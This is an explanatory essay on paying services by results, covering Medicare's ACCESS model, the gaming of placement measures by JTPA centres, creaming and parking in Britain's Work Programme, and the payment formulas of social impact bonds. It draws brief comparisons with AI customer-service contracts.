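The blood pressure target is either a final reading below 130 or a fall of at least 15 points, so this patient meets it at 145. (CMS's earlier description of the model gave a 10-point fall as an example.) Measuring from each patient's starting point is meant to make organisations less reluctant to accept people who are far from healthy. The other targets in this track cover weight, blood sugar and cholesterol, though the last two apply only to patients with prediabetes or abnormal cholesterol. Other tracks cover more advanced heart, kidney and metabolic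 disease; chronic pain, which pays just $180; and depression and anxiety.

#### Where it could go wrong

A patient who meets three targets out of four counts as a failure, and the maximum fee is $360 per patient however many targets there are. If each target has an independent 80% chance of being met, a patient with two targets succeeds 64% of the time and one with four succeeds 41% of the time. With the same standard of care, an organisation whose patients all had two targets would pass the 50% threshold, while one whose patients all had four would fail it.

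The threshold also affects which enrolled patients an organisation helps. An organisation with 1,000 patients needs 500 of them to meet their targets. If it expects 450 to do so, it gains most by helping the 50 others who are closest. If it expects 600, it earns nothing from further improvement. CMS hopes to counter this by publishing each organisation's risk-adjusted results. According to the CMS overview, the threshold will rise with each year of participation, although it is 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

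The CMS programme also faces the problem that British doctors' blood pressure readings revealed. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and people often seek treatment after an unusually high reading. A patient whose average is 150 might join at 160 and come back at 145 without any treatment. An organisation that took many readings could exaggerate the apparent improvement by submitting the highest at the start and the lowest at the end. CMS doesn't accept patients' own reports of their blood pressure, and it collects quarterly readings for audits, which should make crude selection easier to catch. The pain and mental health tracks, however, depend on questionnaires that patients fill in themselves.

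A result doesn't have to last the year. Organisations can submit final pain and mental health scores up to 180 days early, and CMS won't cancel a success if the patient later gets worse. Someone whose back pain eases in the seventh month and returns in the eighth still counts as a success. Many people with back pain or depression improve for a while whatever they do, and the payment formula doesn't compare them with similar people outside the programme.

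Some of the rules are stricter than those for AI customer service. Patients who drop out, can't be reached, or have no final measurement stay in the calculation as failures. Under the usual contract for a customer-service agent, a case often counts as a success if the customer stops replying. CMS allows for ordinary dropouts by setting the threshold at 50% instead of guessing why each patient left.

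The organisation also doesn't pay for medicines, which Medicare covers separately, so it can meet a weight or cholesterol target by arranging a prescription. That may be what the patient needs, but the programme's savings will depend on the drug bill as well as the $360.

#### No results yet

Patients could first join in July 2026, so the earliest year of care ends in July 2027, and organisations have until early September to report the final measurements. There is no evidence yet that ACCESS improves health or saves money. CMS is nevertheless expanding it to include chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with giving up tobacco, according to Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reports that officials also want other insurers to adopt similar payments.

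Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that Medicare is adding financial risk faster than many providers can build the data systems to manage it, and that this mismatch is a significant reason earlier programmes had mixed results. Technology companies are probably better prepared to build these systems than small medical practices are. They are also better equipped to identify which patients and readings bring in money.

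## What happened when job programmes were paid for placements?

Getting someone into work looks easier to measure than improving their health, because on any given day a person either has a job or doesn't. From the early 1980s, the United States rewarded local training centres for the share of their trainees who found work. From 2011, Britain paid contractors when unemployed people got jobs and kept them. Both programmes let these organisations partly choose whom they helped, and the American one also let them influence the date on which a result counted.

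### The American training standards

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) left training for poor Americans to more than 620 local centres, which could largely decide whom to admit and how to train them. The aim was to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have earned without training, but estimating what they would have earned is slow and expensive. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, mention a randomised evaluation of 16 centres that took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore used quick substitutes, mainly the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre formally closed their case.

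A centre in a depressed town would score badly on this measure even if its training was good, so the department adjusted each centre's target. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) gives the example of a hypothetical centre in 1987. Its target started at 62.4%, a level that three quarters of centres had exceeded in earlier years. The formula deducted 0.276 points for each percentage point that the centre's share of welfare recipients was above the national average, and 0.623 points for each extra point of local unemployment. These and six other adjustments brought the target to 56.6%.

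Centres that beat their targets received a larger budget. In 1987 the average award was 7% of a centre's budget. At least 70% of the award had to go on training, but the rest could go on staff pay, which Courty and Marschke estimate might have raised salaries by as much as 15%. They found little evidence that centres paid that much in bonuses. The measures used averages, so a centre could do well by enrolling a few promising people and leaving money unspent. Mississippi tried to prevent this by reserving part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

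### Choosing when to count

Under the programme that JTPA replaced, centres could decide when to close a case. Closing the case of someone without a job would count as a failure, and some cases stayed open for two or three years after the person's last contact with the programme. JTPA required centres to close a case once the person had gone 90 days without training.

Centres could still close a case at any time in those 90 days, and they chose the timing that produced the best scores. On average, they closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended, since the trainee might soon lose it. If the trainee found a job later, they closed the case as soon as the job started. They kept all other cases open until the 90 days ran out.

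The choice of when to report a trainee can make a big difference when people move in and out of work. If unemployed trainees each have a 10% chance of finding a job in any week, about three quarters will find one within 13 weeks. The centre can record each of them as a success on their first day of work, even if the job lasts only a fortnight. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had reported trainees on the day training ended.

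Some of that difference was legitimate, because people often need a few weeks to find work after a course. The way centres timed case closures at the end of the financial year is harder to defend. Suppose a centre with a target of 64% has closed 100 cases, 65 of them with jobs, and still has ten unemployed former trainees on its books. If it closes those ten cases now, its rate falls to 59% and it loses the award, so it waits until the new year. If 80 of the 100 had found work, it could close the ten cases, still pass comfortably and get a better start to the next year. It should also close them if only 45 had found work, because it would miss the award anyway. Centres did tend to close these cases sooner when they were far above or far below their targets.

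The centres that gamed the measure most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that gaming harmed the programme's real goal. They think that monitoring cases to choose the best closing date took resources away from training. That is plausible, but badly run centres might have been both more inclined to game the measure and worse at training people.

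Around 1990 the department moved the main measurements to three months after a case closed. It also dropped a measure of spending per job found, which had discouraged longer courses. When Courty and Marschke surveyed centres about the change, nine of the eleven administrators who answered said staff had begun monitoring people until the three months were up. One centre telephoned former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others pressed employers to keep people on until the thirteenth week, or helped with childcare and transport, but none of the centres kept in touch afterwards.

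Some of this help was probably useful, since childcare can determine whether someone keeps a job. But the centres had a reason to provide it only until outcomes were measured. JTPA's successor, the Workforce Investment Act, extended the period to six months, which made the exact start date less important but delayed feedback to managers.

Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, so that a centre can't prepare for a particular date. The same approach would suit AI customer service. A follow-up on a random day in the next three months would give the provider a reason to care whether its solution lasts.

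### Did placements predict lasting gains?

Even an honestly recorded job is a poor basis for payment if it is a poor measure of how much the training helped. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) tested this in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* with data from the National JTPA Study, which randomly divided accepted applicants at 16 centres into a group that could receive training and one barred from it for 18 months.

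A randomised experiment shows the average effect on a group, but not how much any one person gained. Heckman and colleagues therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job. They checked whether the subgroups with the best short-term results had also gained the most from the programme over 18 and 30 months.

The measures were very weakly related to gains, and none explained more than about 12% of their variation between subgroups. For women, 15 of the 16 estimates were negative, though most were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When a subgroup of women left the programme with an average hourly wage one dollar higher, their estimated gain in earnings over 18 months was $578 lower. The employment measures predicted gains somewhat better for men, but only three of eight estimates were positive and marginally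 significant.

Measuring results three months after people left the programme usually made the predictions worse. So although the reform around 1990 reduced centres' control over timing, it doesn't seem to have produced a better measure of what training achieved.

Placements might be a misleading measure of how much a programme helps people. Someone who would have found a well-paid job anyway looks like a success but gains nothing from the programme. Someone else may be inspired to go back to college, which reduces their earnings now but may raise them for decades, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002).

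Heckman and colleagues review six similar studies, of which four reached much the same conclusion and two had more mixed results. The most favourable study examined a programme that trained fairly similar people for one occupation, home health aide, so differences in placement were perhaps more likely to reflect the training.

The awards may still have done some good. The targets might have made staff work harder for everyone they enrolled, and the analysis couldn't detect that. The results are much stronger evidence against using placement rates to decide who benefits most from training.

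Rewarding a measure can also make it less informative. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke test whether a measure's correlation with the organisation's real goal falls once the measure is rewarded. Their data from a public organisation are consistent with such a fall, which Baker's theory predicts.

### Whom the centres chose

Creaming means choosing the people most likely to produce a good recorded result. JTPA centres had an incentive to do this, because a trainee with a good work history could raise a centre's employment rate even if the training taught them nothing.

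A study of Tennessee by Anderson and colleagues, which Heckman and colleagues review, estimated that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. That gap reflects people's own decisions about whether to apply as well as creaming by staff. Many of the least educated had never heard of the programme. Better evidence of creaming comes from the last stage of admission, where staff had the most influence. Among people whom centres had already accepted, those who were black, poorer, less educated or without recent work were less likely to be enrolled.

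*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) examined everyone who applied to one centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, over two years and found that caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants. The targets may have restrained the caseworkers' wish to help the neediest. The study covered only one of more than 600 centres, but it shows that staff don't always follow the financial incentive. Software that selects or routes cases has no such preference for the neediest unless someone builds it in.

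Creaming isn't necessarily wasteful either. Heckman and colleagues estimated how gains from training varied with earnings, assuming that training didn't change anyone's earnings rank. Women in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months, while most of the others gained about $800 and those in the top tenth gained more. On these figures, reserving places for the bottom fifth would have wasted money. But women on welfare seemed to gain more than other women over 30 months, which suggests that favouring the most employable could have modestly reduced the total gains.

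The law directed training to people who could benefit from it and were "most in need", two aims that can conflict. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke studied tried to protect the neediest by paying centres extra for enrolling people such as school dropouts and older workers. Britain later built a similar idea into the fees for its own programme.

### Britain's Work Programme

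Britain launched the Work Programme in June 2011 to replace several earlier schemes. It supported nearly two million people by 2017 and cost £2.9 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*. Public Sector Executive reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had 40 contracts with 18 main contractors. The department let the contractors design their own services and paid them mainly for getting people into work and helping them stay there.

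The programme recorded 630,000 jobs lasting 13 or 26 weeks, a stricter test than having a job on a single day. The average cost was about £4,600 per job. Contractors could collect the fee even if the person would have found the job without them, so the cost per additional job was higher.

The department sent claimants to the contractors, so the contractors had less opportunity for creaming at enrolment than the American centres did. But they could still decide how much help each person got. Neglecting people who are unlikely to bring in a fee is called parking, and it can happen even when everyone is enrolled.

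The department tried to prevent creaming and parking by dividing claimants into nine payment groups with different fees. The groups depended on the type of benefit a person had been claiming (Carter and Whitworth, 2015, *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*). The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme executive summary* (2014) gives ordinary jobseekers as an example of people who were easier to help. Its example of a harder group is new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their ability to work.

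#### Results by group

The government expected contractors to help 40% of the largest group, while the auditors predicted 26%, according to HuffPost's *Work Programme NAO Report Finds 'Real Risks'*. By 2014, after a poor start, the programme was performing as well overall as earlier schemes. For harder-to-help groups, the auditors found no improvement over those schemes, according to Peters (2014) in *Auditors and boroughs criticise employment programme*. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation and a critic of the programme, said that only half the intended number of sick and disabled people had found work and that contractors seemed to be spending less than half of what they had promised on support.

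Poor results alone don't prove that contractors parked people, because someone with a serious illness will usually find it harder to get a job even with excellent help. Contractors themselves gave more direct evidence. Many told researchers that creaming and parking were unavoidable under payment by results, according to Civil Society's *'Creaming and parking' are inevitable side effects of Work Programme, research suggests* (2013). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also concluded that contractors were parking people they considered too hard to help. Its chair, Margaret Hodge, asked the department to publish what each contractor spent on each payment group, according to Public Finance's *PAC highlights Work Programme flaws*. Those figures would have been much better evidence than placement rates, although they wouldn't have shown who within each group got the help.

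*Report highlights flaws in Work Programme* (Sullivan, 2014) also reported the auditors' estimate that contractors were likely to be entitled to £31 million in bonuses in 2014–15, compared with £6 million under an accurate measure of performance. Even the worst performers would qualify. BBC News' *'Flawed' Work Programme contracts costing millions, watchdog says* reported that the department disputed the figures and said it had not paid any bonuses.

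### Why higher fees didn't protect the hardest cases

A higher fee for a group that is harder to place gives a contractor more reason to work with that group as a whole. Some people in the group may still be unprofitable to help, because the contractor compares the cost of helping each person with how much that help raises the chance of collecting the fee.

Suppose two people are in the same group. Priya has a bad back but worked until last year, and £600 of coaching would raise her chance of a lasting job from 20% to 35%. Tom has been ill for a decade, and £1,500 of support would raise his from 2% to 12%. Helping them costs an average of £1,050 each and adds an average of 12.5 percentage points, so a fee of £8,400 per job would just cover the cost of helping both.

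| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of help | £600 | £1,500 |
| Increase in the chance of a job | 15 points | 10 points |
| Expected extra income at a fee of £8,400 | £1,260 | £840 |
| Contractor's gain from helping | £660 | −£660 |

The contractor makes £660 by helping Priya and would lose the same amount by helping Tom. It therefore parks Tom, even though the government set the fee correctly for the average member of the group. To make Tom worth helping, the fee would have to exceed £15,000. At that fee, the contractor would spend £600 on coaching Priya and expect to collect £5,250 for her, of which £3,000 would reflect the chance that she would have found a job anyway.

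Two separate fees would solve the problem, but the government has to be able to tell Priya and Tom apart, and their previous benefit doesn't show the difference. In *Support for all in the UK Work Programme*, Rees, Whitworth and Carter found creaming and parking, which they blame on payment groups that were too diverse, fees that were poorly matched to people's needs, intense pressure on costs and extremely ambitious targets. A contractor that is short of money will find it particularly hard to spend £1,500 on a 10-point improvement.

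JTPA's adjusted targets had the same weakness. They allowed for a centre's share of welfare recipients but not for trainees' employment histories. If welfare recipients made up an extra 10% of a centre's trainees, its target fell by about 2.8 points, whether they had last worked a month ago or ten years ago. A centre could therefore gain by enrolling recipients who had worked recently. Similarly, an AI provider that charged more for complex support requests would still have a reason to focus on the easiest of them.

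Smaller, more uniform groups would leave less room for selection, but they would require details about health, skills and work history. If contractors supplied those details, they could earn more by making people look harder to help, much as American hospitals' scores improved when they recorded more diagnoses. Previous benefit type is less open to this because the government already knows it and a contractor can't easily change it.

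### The government's estimate of the effect

The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020* estimated the programme's effect by comparing people who were eligible before it ended with similar people who would have been eligible after it closed. It found that participants spent 46 more days in work and off benefits, and 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits, than the comparison group over two years.

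An extra 46 days is worthwhile, but it is only about 6% of two years. Time on benefits fell by 24 days more than time in work rose. Some people may have had work that the records missed, while others may have stopped claiming without finding a job. Both groups would have counted as successes under a contract that paid for each person who left benefits.

For each £1 it spent, the department recovered an estimated 83p within two years, with a range from 56p to £1.10. The estimated benefit to society was £1.75. Extending the trend to four years raised these estimates to £1.76 and £3.51. On the central estimates, then, the programme paid for itself within the department's budget only if the gains lasted beyond the observed period.

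The estimate covers only jobseekers aged 25 and over who had been claiming for a year, as FE News explains. They were the largest group but also one of the easier ones to help, so we can't tell from the result whether people like Tom benefited. The Cabinet Office's *The work programme* notes that the effects were smaller for some participants.

The evaluation also measures the effect of the whole programme, including the extra help the government was paying for, so it can't isolate the effect of paying by results. For that, the government would have had to give some contractors the same money as a flat fee. The closest available comparison is with earlier schemes, which had similar overall results, although the job market and the participants could have differed.

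In a 2014 report summarised on its *Work programme* page, the Public Accounts Committee asked for control groups to measure the programme's additional effect. The department published its full impact assessment in November 2020, three years after the programme ended and too late to affect what it paid for any job.

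## Did social impact bonds solve the measurement problem?

In a social impact bond, the parties agree at the start how to estimate a service's effect, and the government pays only after an outside evaluator has made the estimate. The first one, for men leaving Peterborough prison, began in 2010.

### How the contract works

Suppose a city wants fewer teenagers to return to jail. Under a social impact bond, investors put up $1 million, usually through an intermediary, often a non-profit, that manages the contract. A charity spends the money on a service for 500 teenagers. After a year or two, an evaluator compares the number who returned to jail with the counterfactual, an estimate of how many would have returned without the service. If returns fell by at least the agreed target, say 10%, the city repays the investors with interest. Otherwise it owes nothing and the investors lose their money.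 If a foundation or aid donor pays instead of a government, the contract is called a development impact bond.

The charity gets paid as it does the work, so a small organisation doesn't have to survive for years waiting for a payment that may not come. It also has less to gain from flattering figures, and it doesn't produce the figures itself. In AI customer service, by contrast, the company that charges for a resolution usually also counts it, and the American training centres chose when to close a case.

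But the investors still want a good result, and they help negotiate the target and the formula. The evaluator can only apply the terms the parties signed. The four contracts below used very different formulas.

| Contract | Target | Assumed counterfactual | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterborough, England | 7.5% fewer reconvictions | Similar men leaving other prisons | 9.0% fewer | Full repayment plus 3% a year |
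| Rikers Island, New York | 10% fewer days back in jail | Similar teenagers from earlier years, adjusted for the citywide trend | No significant change | Nothing from the city; the lender lost $1.2 million |
| Preschool in Utah | A payment for each flagged child who avoided special education | Nearly all flagged children would have needed it | 109 of 110 avoided it in the first year | $260,000–270,000 for that year |
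| Educate Girls, India | 5,592 extra learning levels, plus an enrolment target | Pupils in randomly chosen comparison villages | 8,940 extra levels | Full repayment plus 15% |

### Peterborough

Seventeen investors committed £5 million to the Peterborough scheme, according to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough social impact bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*. The money paid for the One Service, which helped men who had served less than a year. Caseworkers and volunteers met them before release and could support them for up to 12 months afterwards.

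Men could refuse the help, but the contract counted everyone who left the prison after a short sentence, so the service couldn't improve its score by picking easy clients. The contract also counted reconvictions instead of the share of men who reoffended. Cutting a persistent thief's convictions from six a year to three therefore counted as progress, while a yes-or-no measure would have recorded him as a failure both times. This gave the service a reason not to neglect its hardest cases.

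The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, explained that assessors matched the first 936 men with 9,360 similar prisoners released elsewhere. *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, the official summary, reports that reconvictions were 8.4% lower than in the comparison group for the first cohort and 9.7% lower for the second. Both cohorts fell short of the 10% reduction that would have triggered an early payment. Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017) reported that the combined reduction of 9.0% beat the overall target of 7.5%, and investors got their money back with 3% a year. Pioneers Post's *Peterborough social impact bond investors see 3% interest* (2017) adds that the contract prevented the intermediary, Social Finance, from disclosing the total cost. Outsiders therefore can't work out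 what the government paid for each reconviction avoided.

#### A result near the threshold

The estimate was less certain than the payment suggests. *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Dorsett, 2017) reports that a second team tried to reproduce the first cohort's 8.4% without the original code and got 2.6%. The difference is within the margin of error. But if 2.6% had been used to calculate the payment, the two-cohort average would have been about 6.2%, and the investors would have missed the target.

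The measured result also depended on how the sample was defined. Under the first cohort's rules, a man who left another prison, reoffended and then left Peterborough in the same period counted in the Peterborough group. This made the One Service look worse, because it added men who had already gone back to prison once. For the second cohort, the assessors classified each man by his first release. Dorsett tested both rules on the second cohort and found a reduction of 6.7% under the old rule, below the 7.5% target, and 12.7% under the new one, above it.

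Dorsett used a slightly different set of comparison prisons from the official evaluation, so these figures don't replace the official ones. The difference between the two sets of figures isn't statistically significant. There is also no sign of manipulation. The researchers matched prisoners using data that excluded reoffending, so they couldn't choose a comparison group based on its results. The contract's flaw was making an all-or-nothing payment depend on an uncertain estimate.

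Dorsett's margins of error give a rough estimate of how often such a contract would pay for a useless service or fail to pay for an effective one. With two cohorts of this size, a useless service would meet the 7.5% target about 2% of the time, and one that cut reconvictions by 10% would miss it about a quarter of the time. If the scheme had covered a quarter as many men, the useless service would have met the target about 15% of the time.

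The government moved the third cohort to an ordinary fee in July 2014, a month before the first cohort's results came out. It did so because it was introducing compulsory supervision for all short-sentence prisoners, which would have duplicated the One Service.

### Rikers Island

Goldman Sachs lent money for ABLE, a programme that gave a form of cognitive behavioural therapy to 16- to 18-year-olds in New York's Rikers Island jail. Nearly half of the teenagers who left the jail returned within a year. The city would repay the loan if the teenagers spent at least 10% fewer days in jail during the 12 months after release.

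The Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the programme. It first tried a randomised trial in which some housing units received the therapy and others did not (Parsons, Weiss and Wei, 2016, *Impact Evaluation of the Adolescent Behavioral Learning Experience (ABLE) Program*). The jail kept moving people for security and space reasons, and about 40% of the teenagers left the unit the researchers had assigned them to. Vera gave up on the trial and compared teenagers in the jail in 2013 with similar ones from 2006 to 2010.

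The 2013 group spent an average of 37.2 days back in jail, 13% more than the earlier group's 32.8. Over the same period, days back in jail also rose by 8% among 19-year-olds, who weren't eligible for ABLE. Vera therefore raised the earlier group's figure by 8%, to 35.4 days, which left a gap of 5% that could easily be chance. The same adjustment would have protected the city if the trend had gone the other way. If time back in jail had fallen by 12% for everybody, a simple before-and-after comparison would have meant paying Goldman for a programme that did nothing.

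The programme ended in August 2015 and the city repaid none of the loan. Goldman had lent $7.2 million by then. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the mayor who launched the scheme, had guaranteed most of the loan and paid $6 million, so Goldman lost $1.2 million, or 17% of what it had lent. ImpactAlpha's *The prison reform fail that shocked the social impact bond market* calculated that a fourth year would have raised the bank's exposure to $2.4 million, because the guarantee was capped.

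Investors are supposed to choose programmes carefully because they lose money if a programme fails. A lender that risks 17 cents of each dollar has much less reason to be careful. The evidence for the therapy chosen here was mixed. A review of many studies had found that it slightly reduced reoffending, but Parsons and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment with young offenders that found no effect. Nobody had tried the therapy on teenagers in a big-city jail. Only 11% of those who attended at least one session completed all twelve steps.

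### Utah

Goldman and the investor J.B. Pritzker lent $7 million to expand a preschool programme for children from poor families in Salt Lake County. Each child took a picture vocabulary test on entry, and the evaluator flagged those who scored at least two standard deviations below the national average, as only about 3% of all children do. The investors would receive $2,470 for each year through sixth grade in which a flagged child didn't use special education, according to *The Utah High Quality Preschool Program*, a fact sheet from United Way of Salt Lake, the charity that managed the deal. The payment was 95% of what the state would have spent on the child's special education that year.

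The first cohort had 595 children. Of the 110 who were flagged, only one used special education in kindergarten. *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don’t* (Spencer, 2018) reports a payout of $260,000. Bellwether's *‘Stone Soup,’ Pre-K Edition* (2015) reports nearly $270,000, which matches the formula, since 109 × $2,470 = $269,230.

#### Paying for what would have happened anyway

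The formula credits the preschool with every flagged child who stayed out of special education. That would be about right if nearly all of them would otherwise have ended up there. *Investing in Our Future*, by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who worked on the project, says its designers assumed that 95% of these children were at risk of failing at school and being referred for assessment. But according to the Center for Global Development's *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact?*, experts predicted that only about a third of children with such scores would need special education.

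The table shows how much the state would really have saved in the first year under different assumptions, at $2,600 per child.

| Flagged children who would have needed special education without preschool | Children the preschool kept out | Real saving | Payment to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (95%) | 104 | $270,400 | $269,230 |
| 37 (a third) | 36 | $93,600 | $269,230 |
| 11 (10%) | 10 | $26,000 | $269,230 |
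| 1 (preschool made no difference) | 0 | $0 | $269,230 |

The payment is the same in every row because no one measured the first column under the contract. If the experts' prediction was right, the payers spent almost three times what they saved that year, even if the preschool was extremely effective.

On the experts' figures, the investors could have come out ahead even if the preschool had helped no one. If it had no effect and a third of the flagged children went on to need special education, as predicted, the investors would still have been paid for the other 73, or about $180,000 a year. The Center for Global Development says the investors would lose their money if more than half of the children needed special education.

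The designers got their optimistic figure from an earlier study of the same preschool. Crim, who ran United Way of Salt Lake, explains that 238 of the 737 children in that study were flagged and only 11 of them had used special education by third grade. That is a success rate of 95%, but all 737 children had attended the preschool, so the result could mean either that the preschool worked very well or that the test flagged hundreds of children who would not have needed special education anyway.

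The test is suspect for two reasons. First, many children in the district speak another language at home, which can lower a score on an English vocabulary test without indicating a disability. Dugger, an investor and campaigner for early education who defends the project, replies that bilingual children who are delayed in one language are typically delayed in both. Second, if an assessment during preschool found that a child needed special education, the project's rules let the child stay in preschool but excluded them from the payment calculation. This removed some of the children most likely to count as failures later.

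No one had to cheat for this to happen. Only the evaluator knew which children were flagged, so teachers couldn't steer them away from special education to please the investors. Separating the provider from the evaluator protected the count of children in special education from manipulation, but it didn't fix the assumption used to convert that count into payments.

Dubno and colleagues defend the formula as the best one available. The state couldn't identify which children had never attended preschool, so they couldn't build a proper comparison group, and their main aim was to get more children into preschool. The project eventually gave places to 2,681 children. The Center for Global Development adds that other research shows good preschools reduce the need for special education, and that the contract capped the investors' return at five percentage points above the municipal borrowing rate.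 The cap limits the profit from an inflated counterfactual, but it doesn't stop investors from getting their capital back when the service has failed, even though they were supposed to risk losing it.

### Educate Girls

The Indian contract came closest to solving the problem. Educate Girls, a charity, sent volunteers to teach in village schools in Rajasthan and persuaded families to enrol girls who were out of school. UBS Optimus Foundation provided $270,000 upfront, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) agreed to pay up to $422,000 for results, according to a presentation by the US research institute Brookings (2018). About 80% of the payment depended on learning.

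IDinsight's *Educate Girls DIB Final Evaluation Report* (2018) describes a three-year randomised trial that compared pupils in villages with and without the programme. The evaluators tested pupils in Hindi, English and mathematics and graded each subject from A to E. If a pupil in a programme village rose three levels and a similar pupil elsewhere rose two, only the extra level counted towards the payment. Learning that would have happened anyway therefore added nothing, whereas in Utah a child who would have done well anyway added $2,470 a year to the payment.

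By the end of the second year, the programme had reached only about half of its three-year learning target, but it finished at 160% of the target. *Educate Girls*, by the Government Outcomes Lab, a research group at the University of Oxford, quotes the charity's founder, Safeena Husain, as saying that the data exposed weaknesses and led staff to redesign the curriculum "from scratch" and retrain.

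That is what a results contract should encourage, though staff may also have learned to teach what the test covered. Randomisation can't rule this out, because the comparison schools had no reason to do the same. The enrolment payment rested on weaker evidence. CIFF's *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond delivers impressive results, surpassing both target outcomes* (2018) reports that 92% of the out-of-school girls the programme identified had enrolled. IDinsight had no comparison group for this measure, so some of the girls might have enrolled without any help.

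### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that bonds give providers more freedom, produce better evidence and cost the public little when a service fails. They don't claim that every bond finds an effective service.

Educate Girls is good evidence of flexibility, since an ordinary grant might have tied the charity to its original curriculum. At Peterborough, caseworkers could decide what each man needed. But Civil Society's *Peterborough SIB did not foster innovation, evaluation finds* reports that an official evaluation concluded the pilot had succeeded without necessarily encouraging innovation. Investors who lose money on failures have a reason to prefer familiar methods. Spencer reports that child advocacy groups see this as an advantage, because it favours programmes that have already worked. The same preference also makes bonds less likely to fund work on problems that nobody yet knows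 how to solve.

The argument that social impact bonds produce useful evidence is also strong. Anderson and Phillips (2015), in *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond*, call the Rikers contract a success because the city found out that the therapy didn't work. They worked for Bloomberg Philanthropies and Goldman, so they had an interest in saying so, but the programme did stop within months of the finding. Public programmes often continue for years after disappointing evaluations, or are never evaluated. Still, the city learned this from Vera's study, and a city can commission such a study without borrowing from a bank.

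As with the Work Programme, none of these evaluations isolates the effect of the payment rule. The trial in India compared the Educate Girls programme with no programme, so it shows that the programme worked but not whether the payment rule improved it.

Under an ordinary contract, taxpayers would have paid the whole cost of the Rikers programme. Anderson and Phillips write that New Yorkers "didn't spend a penny" on it, though it took up city officials' time, and Bloomberg Philanthropies' $6 million could have gone to something else.

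This protection costs the payer extra when the service succeeds. In India, CIFF had to repay the $270,000 plus 15%, or about $310,000. If a bond repays everything plus 15% after a success and nothing after a failure, the payer saves money on average only when the chance of success is below about 87% (1 / 1.15). A government that is very confident in a service would therefore do better to buy it directly. The insurance may be worthwhile if the government has doubts, but investors will then want a higher return, a guarantee or an easier target.

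### What 300 contracts can and can't tell us

The Government Outcomes Lab's dataset, the largest public one, had reached 300 impact bonds by November 2024 (Government Outcomes Lab, *INDIGO milestone 300 impact bonds and counting*, 2024). It may not reliably show how many of them worked. Outes Velarde's *INDIGO Impact Bond Insights* (2024) warns that the data may be incomplete or inaccurate, because most of it comes from projects that volunteer to share it, and organisations with good results are probably keener to do so. *The Impact Bond Dataset*, by Carter, Outes Velarde and colleagues, describes the partnerships as rich in data in principle but notes that data has historically been scarce.

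Even complete repayment records wouldn't give a success rate. Investors got their money back in India after a randomised trial and received payments in Utah based on an assumption, but a simple count would treat both as equal successes. A rising number of repaid bonds could therefore reflect better services or easier targets. To tell which, researchers would need to know how each contract's counterfactual was estimated and how hard its target was to reach.

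Good measurement is also expensive for small contracts. The Educate Girls bond involved five organisations, including a specialist designer and an evaluator, for $270,000 of working capital. Peterborough needed two teams of assessors, a review of their methods and a separate evaluation of how the contract operated. Much of this work costs about the same whatever the size of the service. If design, legal work and evaluation cost $300,000 (an invented figure), they would more than double the cost of the Educate Girls project but add only about 3% to the $9.6 million originally planned for Rikers. The parties to a small contract therefore have a strong reason to choose a cheaper measure, such as attendance or placements, and skip the comparison group. Saig and colleagues' AI contracts had a similar problem with the cost of checking answers.

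### Outcomes funds

Governments have tried to spread these costs through outcomes funds, which pay for results across many contracts and let projects share definitions, prices and data. Britain's £70 million Life Chances Fund supported 29 projects between 2016 and 2025, according to *Social Outcomes Partnerships* by the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Transforming public services* reports that the projects reached more than 50,000 people.

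That is an average of £2.4 million and about 1,700 people per project, close to the number of men in Peterborough's two cohorts. Even with a good comparison group, it would have been hard to distinguish a modest benefit from luck in a typical project. In the same publication, the government says the fund showed that these partnerships "deliver results". The number of people reached is not evidence of that, because it would be the same if the services had done nothing for them.

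In July 2025 the government announced a much larger successor, the £500 million Better Futures Fund. It claimed the fund was the largest of its kind in the world, as Pioneers Post's *UK government announces £500m social outcomes fund to support vulnerable children* (2025) reported. The fund is meant to help up to 200,000 children, young people and relatives in England over ten years, at an average of £2,500 each. Payments will depend on measurable improvements in areas such as school attainment and youth employment.

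The Better Futures Fund's first round offers up to £37 million for contracts that can start quickly, according to UK Fundraising's *UK government seeks delivery partner for £500mn Better Futures Fund* (2026). DCMS's *Better Futures Fund Round 1 Delivery Partner* gives the round's total as £39.8 million. If the difference pays for the organisation that runs the round, administration takes about 7% of the total, not counting what projects spend on lawyers or evaluators. A separate learning service will get up to £2.6 million by 2031.

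The government published details of how to apply on 9 September 2026, so there are no results yet. Much will depend on whether its contracts pay for every recorded improvement, as Utah's did, or only for gains beyond those of a comparison group.

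## Could a general-purpose assistant be paid by results?

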